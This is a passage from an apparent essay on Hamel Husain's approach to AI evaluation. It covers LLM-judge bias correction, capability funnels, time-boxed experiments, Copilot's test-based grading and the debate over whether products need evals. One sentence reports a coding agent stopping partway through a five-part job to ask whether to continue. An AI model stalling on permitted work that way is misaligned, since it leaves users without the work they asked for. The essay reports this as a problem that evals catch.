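Here that is (0.66 + 0.7 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.7 − 1) = 0.36 / 0.6 = 60%. For the judge that passes everything, the denominator is zero, and no correction is possible because its verdicts contain no information.

The formula comes from medical testing, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to LLM judges. The paper shows that a judge with these error rates overstates quality when the true pass rate is below 75% and understates it when the rate is above 75%. The judge therefore makes improvements look smaller than they are. If the true pass rate rose from 60% to 80%, the judge's figure would rise only from 66% to 78%.

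The labels are easy to mix up because *AI Evals* uses "positive" for an output that contains a failure, the reverse of the convention here. Someone who put rates from one convention into the other's formula would swap 0.9 and 0.7 and estimate the true pass rate at 93% instead of 60%. The evals course's free Python library, *judgy*, does the calculation with 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail.

The accuracy of the correction depends on how well the two rates are estimated. Husain and Shankar suggest labelling 100 to 200 examples for each kind of failure and reserving 40–45% of them for a final test, ideally with 30 to 50 passes and as many fails. With 50 of each, Lee and colleagues' formula gives a range of about 48% to 73% for the true rate in this example, even if the judge grades an unlimited number of outputs. Narrowing that range to 10 points would take more than 500 labelled examples. A small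 team can still use the judge to find bad outputs, but a three-point rise in the corrected score isn't good evidence that the product has improved.

The rates can also go out of date. The correction still works if the proportion of bad outputs changes, but not if a new kind of failure appears that the judge detects less reliably. Husain therefore advises teams to keep comparing the judge's verdicts with a person's. Because of this upkeep, he and Shankar would build LLM judges only for failures that persist after the obvious fixes and that plain code can't check.

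### Products that are hard to check

All of this assumes that the expert can tell a good output from a bad one in a reasonable time. Clients often tell Husain that their product is too hard to evaluate. In *“It's Hard to Eval” Is a Product Smell* (June 2026), he treats this as a sign of a design problem. If the company's own experts struggle to check an output, its users probably do too, so he now argues that companies should make the product easy to check before they build evals.

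One founder's tool read an injured worker's medical records and wrote an expert report, often 50 pages or longer, for a compensation claim. A doctor was responsible for the report, and checking it against the records could take as long as writing it.

Husain advised the founder to make a research assistant instead. The software would extract relevant facts and link each to its page in the records. It would also point out contradictions, such as a leg test that one doctor recorded as positive and another as negative. The doctor would accept or dismiss each finding and settle the conflicts, and the software would then draft the report from what the doctor had checked. This would also make evals easier, because a grader could check whether a cited page supports a claim instead of judging 50 pages at once.

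Husain presents this as a design sketch and reports no results from it. The design makes errors in the findings easy to catch but does less to reveal omissions. In the sketch, the doctor has 24 findings to review. If the software missed a 25th, such as an earlier back injury, the screen would not show it, and the team would find out only if someone read some of the records in full.

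## Counting experiments instead of features, and how engineers received the essay

The founder's redesigned medical tool might save doctors hours or only move the checking to another screen, and nobody will know until some doctors try it. Husain thinks most AI features are about this uncertain, so they fit poorly into the usual software roadmap, which lists features with delivery dates. He has watched teams commit to plans such as "Launch sentiment analysis by Q2" and then discover that the technology couldn't meet their standards. They lost trust whether they shipped something poor or missed the date.

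Husain argues that nobody knows in advance what an AI feature can achieve, so a promise of a particular result by a particular date is a guess. A team can find out by running experiments, but only if it can measure the results. He therefore recommends that teams set up their evaluation before they commit to features.

The argument is strongest for features nobody has built before. A company whose assistant already books flat viewings can estimate fairly well how long adding cancellations will take. A less certain team can also meet its deadline by promising less, such as sentiment analysis for English reviews only.

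Experiments have also become faster to run since Husain's essay. Cat Wu, who works on Anthropic's coding agent, told Willison (2026) in *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team* that the time between having an idea and building it used to be six to twelve months and had fallen to "maybe even a week". A team that can build a feature in a week can often try it before anyone has to commit to delivering it.

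### The capability funnel

Executives still want to see progress before a feature ships. Bryan Bischof, the former head of AI at the data company Hex, gave Husain a way to show it, which he calls a capability funnel. The team lists levels of usefulness, from the most basic to a complete solution, and reports how far the product gets. Husain's example is a query assistant like Honeycomb's. He gives the levels without numbers, so suppose a team tries the assistant on 100 questions:

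| Level | Questions that reach it | Lost since the level before |
|---|---|---|
| The query is valid | 95 | 5 |
| It runs without errors | 90 | 5 |
| It returns relevant results | 60 | 30 |
| It matches what the user meant | 50 | 10 |
| It solves the user's problem | 40 | 10 |

The table shows the team where to start, which the overall success rate of 40% can't do. For 30 questions, the query runs but returns nothing relevant. Fixing half of those would solve ten more problems, while fixing all five invalid queries would solve about two, assuming the fixed questions then did as well as the others. Both estimates are optimistic because the fixed questions are probably harder than average, but improving relevance would very likely still solve more problems.

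Somebody still has to read the 30 traces to learn why the results were irrelevant. The assistant may be searching the wrong table, or it may not know the company's name for a column.

The funnel suits a query assistant because each level depends on the one before it. A query that doesn't run can't return relevant results. But a leasing assistant can be rude to a renter and still book an appointment for the right date, so its team would need to track rudeness separately.

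### Time-boxes and the moderation project

Eugene Yan, an applied scientist at Amazon when Husain wrote, gives his managers dates for decisions. He takes two weeks to check whether he has the right data, then a month to find out whether AI can solve the problem, then six weeks to build a prototype for an A/B test. If any step fails, he changes course. The company knows after about three months whether the feature is feasible, and if the data is missing, it has lost only two weeks. Yan also spends 15 minutes each week writing an update that includes his failures and takes five minutes to read.

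Husain illustrates the approach with a content-moderation project. Yan told his managers that he didn't know whether their goal was feasible. He gave them a list of techniques he would try and promised an update every two weeks. For two or three months nothing worked. Then a new technique came out, and within a month it had solved most of the problem.

Husain concludes that a feature-based roadmap would have ended the project before the breakthrough. Yan's own time-boxes might have ended it too, since they allow about six weeks to find out whether AI can solve a problem, and nothing had worked by then. Yan could have switched to another technique for the same problem, but then the time-box wouldn't have limited what the company spent.

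The solution also came from outside. Months of failed attempts may have helped Yan to recognise it and use it quickly, though Husain doesn't say so. The company could instead have shelved the project after six weeks, kept the test examples, and tested each promising new method on them. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes a similar benefit, that teams with evals can upgrade to a better model in days, while teams without them face weeks of testing. The moderation story is better evidence for keeping a good test set than for four months of continuous experiments. It is also a success story, and there must be other projects where the breakthrough never came.

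### GitHub Copilot's tests

Husain supports his claim that evaluation should come first with the early development of GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as a programmer types. The Copilot team graded the model using unit tests that many projects on GitHub already had. *AI Evals*, drawing on a talk by John Berryman and Shawn Simister, explains that the team removed the body of a function from a project, had the model write a new one, and ran the project's tests on the result.

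Husain calls this a massive engineering undertaking because the team had to download projects in bulk and get each one's tests running, in many programming languages. The team could then run thousands of experiments and say by what percentage a change had improved quality, though Husain doesn't give any of those percentages.

The model was trained on public code that may have included some of the missing functions, which would raise its test score without making it better at new code. Code can also pass every test and still not be what the programmer wanted. The team therefore also ran A/B tests and tracked whether users accepted suggestions and kept the code afterwards.

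Few companies could copy this, because Copilot's graders already existed, while nobody has written thousands of tests for whether a reply to a renter is awkward. Husain and Shankar recommend a much more modest first setup, in which teams start with error analysis instead of infrastructure and spend 30 minutes reading 20 to 50 outputs after each significant change.

### What a count of experiments measures

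Husain writes that the key metric for an AI roadmap is "experiments run". This is an odd conclusion for an essay that warns against vanity metrics, since a count of experiments is easy to inflate. By this metric, an engineer who changes a word in a prompt 20 times in a morning has done 20 times as much as one who spends two weeks rebuilding the way an assistant reads the calendar.

Running more experiments also produces more false successes. Suppose a team tries 20 changes that make no real difference, and each has a 5% chance of looking like an improvement by luck. The chance that at least one looks like an improvement is 64%. The team should test any promising change again on fresh examples before believing the result.

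Husain probably means the number of experiments as a sign of how fast a team is learning, and a team that runs only two a year does have a problem. But Claude Code's developers use a measure that is harder to game. Wu told Willison that the team gives each feature to Anthropic's own staff first and releases it only if enough of them keep using it. Husain and Shankar also recommend product metrics, such as active users, for tracking progress over long periods, because a team's evals change as the product does. To persuade colleagues that the work is worthwhile, they suggest reporting what it found, as in "we caught 47 issues before users saw them".

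### One measured experiment

Teresa Torres, who teaches product managers, has published a small experiment along with its numerical results. Product Talk's *Get My Eval Test Harness and Run Your First Experiment* uses an imaginary houseplant app called Sprout. A language model reads an interview with a user, writes a short story about that person's first month with the app, and labels the person as still using it, no longer using it, or undecided.

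Torres prepared 15 synthetic interviews full of details that are easy to get wrong. In one, the participant's sister pays for the annual plan. In another, the participant opens the app every morning but has already decided to cancel.

In her first prompt, Torres asks for a vivid story without saying to stick to the transcript. In the second, she adds rules about staying with what the person said and defines each label. Code checks whether every quote appears word for word in the interview. With the second prompt, the share of fabricated quotes fell from 12.5% to 1.7%. Unsupported claims, as measured by an LLM judge, fell from 8.4% to 3.2%, and wrong labels fell to zero. Torres also provides 29 hand-labelled claims for checking the judge.

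The improvement isn't surprising, because the first prompt had an obvious gap and the second filled it. With only 15 stories, 1.7% could be a single bad quote among about 60. But Torres measured several kinds of error, so she would have noticed if the stricter prompt had fixed the quotes but made something else worse.

A different model might also give a different result. Wu's colleague Thariq Shihipar told Willison that the Claude Code team had cut its system prompt by 80% for the newest models, because examples and prohibitions were holding them back. He said this took "a bunch of evals". Torres's extra rules could likewise become unnecessary with a newer model, and she could find out by rerunning the experiment.

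### How people received the essay

People who responded to the essay itself mostly shared it. On the day O'Reilly republished it, Willison (2025) quoted the passage about data viewers on his blog, including the claim about tenfold speed, and added no comment. The podcast Vanishing Gradients based an episode on the essay after Husain discussed it with the host's class. O'Reilly published it twice. These responses show that people found the essay useful, but none tested its claims.

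Husain's other work has drawn stronger reactions. Willison (2024) called the first evals essay "exactly the tutorial I was needing". When the FAQ appeared in July 2025, Willison (2025) wrote that a robust approach to evals was the most important difference between well-engineered AI systems and ones whose makers just hope they work. But two years after the tutorial, he told the Claude Code team that he still didn't have a great feel for how to tell whether changing a system prompt had improved a product.

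In September 2025 Husain and Shankar appeared on Lenny's Newsletter's popular podcast for product managers, in an episode titled *Why AI evals are the hottest new skill for product builders*. In the blog post *Eval Theatre*, published the following August, Steve (2026) called it close to "the canonical text" on the subject.

Many of the people in this discussion have something to sell, and the success stories come largely from people who profit when others believe them. Husain sells a course and consulting on the method the essay recommends, and the essay ends with links to both. He and Shankar had trained over 2,000 people according to the podcast page, and more than 5,000 according to their current FAQ. The Vanishing Gradients page offers $800 off their course and advertises the host's own. Torres's test software is for paying members. None of this makes the advice wrong, and anyone can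 try error analysis for free in a spreadsheet.

### Whether products need evals

Husain bases his roadmap on the premise that a team needs evals. Some engineers disagreed in 2025, and their best example was Claude Code, which Anthropic had supposedly built without any. Lenny's Newsletter gave the claim its own segment and called the "you don't need evals" position misleading.

The claim was roughly true of Claude Code's early development. According to Anthropic, the team started with fast changes based on feedback from staff and outside users. It added evals later, first for narrow areas such as concision and file edits, then for over-engineering. By July 2026 the team was writing evals for behaviour that annoys users, such as telling them to go to sleep, or finishing two parts of a five-part job and asking whether to continue.

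Husain replies on hamel.dev that people who say "evals are dead" build systems that depend on them. A coding agent uses a model that the AI company has already tested on programming tasks. Claude Code's developers are also programmers who use it every day, so they notice when it gets worse. A company that makes a leasing assistant has neither advantage, because no AI company has tested the model on a particular landlord's calendar, and its own engineers don't use the assistant to find flats.

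The angriest attack is *Evals are a scam. And we're being gaslit into believing they aren't*. Its author runs AgentOps, a startup that raised venture capital to sell evals, and now believes most teams need logging, quality assurance and taste instead. The author mostly uses "evals" to mean commercial products with ready-made scores for toxicity or correctness.

AgentOps had worked with a consumer goods company that wanted to survey simulated shoppers instead of real ones. The author proposed asking both groups the same questions and comparing the answers with a chi-squared test, which checks whether two groups differ by more than chance would explain and could be run in a spreadsheet. With a large enough survey, the test would flag even a trivial difference, so the company would also have to decide how big a difference matters. Husain would call this test a product eval, and its strength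 is that it measures what the customer wanted to know.

The author and Husain largely agree about ready-made metrics but disagree about how far a team can rely on its users. The post approvingly quotes an engineer who says that customers let the team know when the AI isn't performing, but some customers leave without complaining. The author also complains about "Merchants of Complexity", who use courses and e-books to sell a way of thinking and the software that goes with it. Husain does sell a course, but his method doesn't require any particular software. By the author's own account, eval companies really sell logging, which is the first thing the post recommends.

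O'Reilly, Husain's publisher, also ran a milder objection. *Evals Are Not All You Need* rejects the word "evals" because people use it for LLM judges, benchmarks, test examples and metrics. Much of the process it describes would still be familiar to Husain's readers. A team checks its automated graders against people, reads unusual conversations from real users, adds measures for new failures and drops measures that always pass.

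However, they want a team to start by collecting 10 to 50 reference answers and writing a rubric before launch. Their sample rubric grades helpfulness as excellent, adequate or poor. Husain and Shankar warn in *AI Evals* that reviewers with a rubric may focus on checking its items and overlook everything else.

Anthropic also favours an early start, warning that evals get harder to build the longer a team waits. It recommends "eval-driven" development, which Husain and Shankar mostly advise against, but it suggests drawing the first 20 to 50 tasks from real failures, so the disagreement is smaller than it sounds. Anthropic also wants tasks on which two experts would independently reach the same verdict, such as whether a refund has gone through. A team can write that test on the first day, but it would be unwise to write one that early for whether a reply sounds sympathetic, because criteria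 drift is likely.

Much of the disagreement is therefore about what "eval" means. Shankar, who wrote *In Defense of AI Evals*, and Husain define evaluation as the systematic measurement of quality, which can include human review and A/B tests. That definition makes their position hard to dispute, because almost any careful team measures quality somehow. If an eval has to be a repeatable check, Claude Code shows that a team can start a good product without one, at least when the developers use the product themselves.

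### *The Revenge of the Data Scientist*

In a talk he published in March 2026, Husain answers people who call evals dead by arguing that evals are ordinary data science under new names. For example, reading traces is exploratory data analysis, and checking an LLM judge against human labels is the same as testing any other classifier. He says engineers without data science training tend to skip these steps and trust whatever score a tool gives them.

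Husain also points to AI agents that work for long periods on their own. OpenAI has described a software project on which its coding agent, Codex, worked for months, with access to logs, metrics and traces that helped it detect when its work was going wrong. Husain considers choosing such metrics a data scientist's job.

In the talk, Husain insisted that language models "cannot look at the data for you". He has softened this part of the argument now that he and Shankar let an agent help with error analysis.

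When Husain posted the hamel.dev link on Hacker News, a forum for programmers, one commenter agreed that the practices were good but doubted they would save data science as a profession. The commenter argued that companies had valued data scientists for building models that made money, and that the language model's supplier now appears to create that value.

The objection is more about jobs than the method, but Husain's essay partly supports it. He gives the prompts and the grading to teachers, lawyers and product managers, and counts failures with a pivot table. A company could follow most of that advice without hiring a data scientist, though it would be more likely to need one to decide whether a three-point rise in a score was real.
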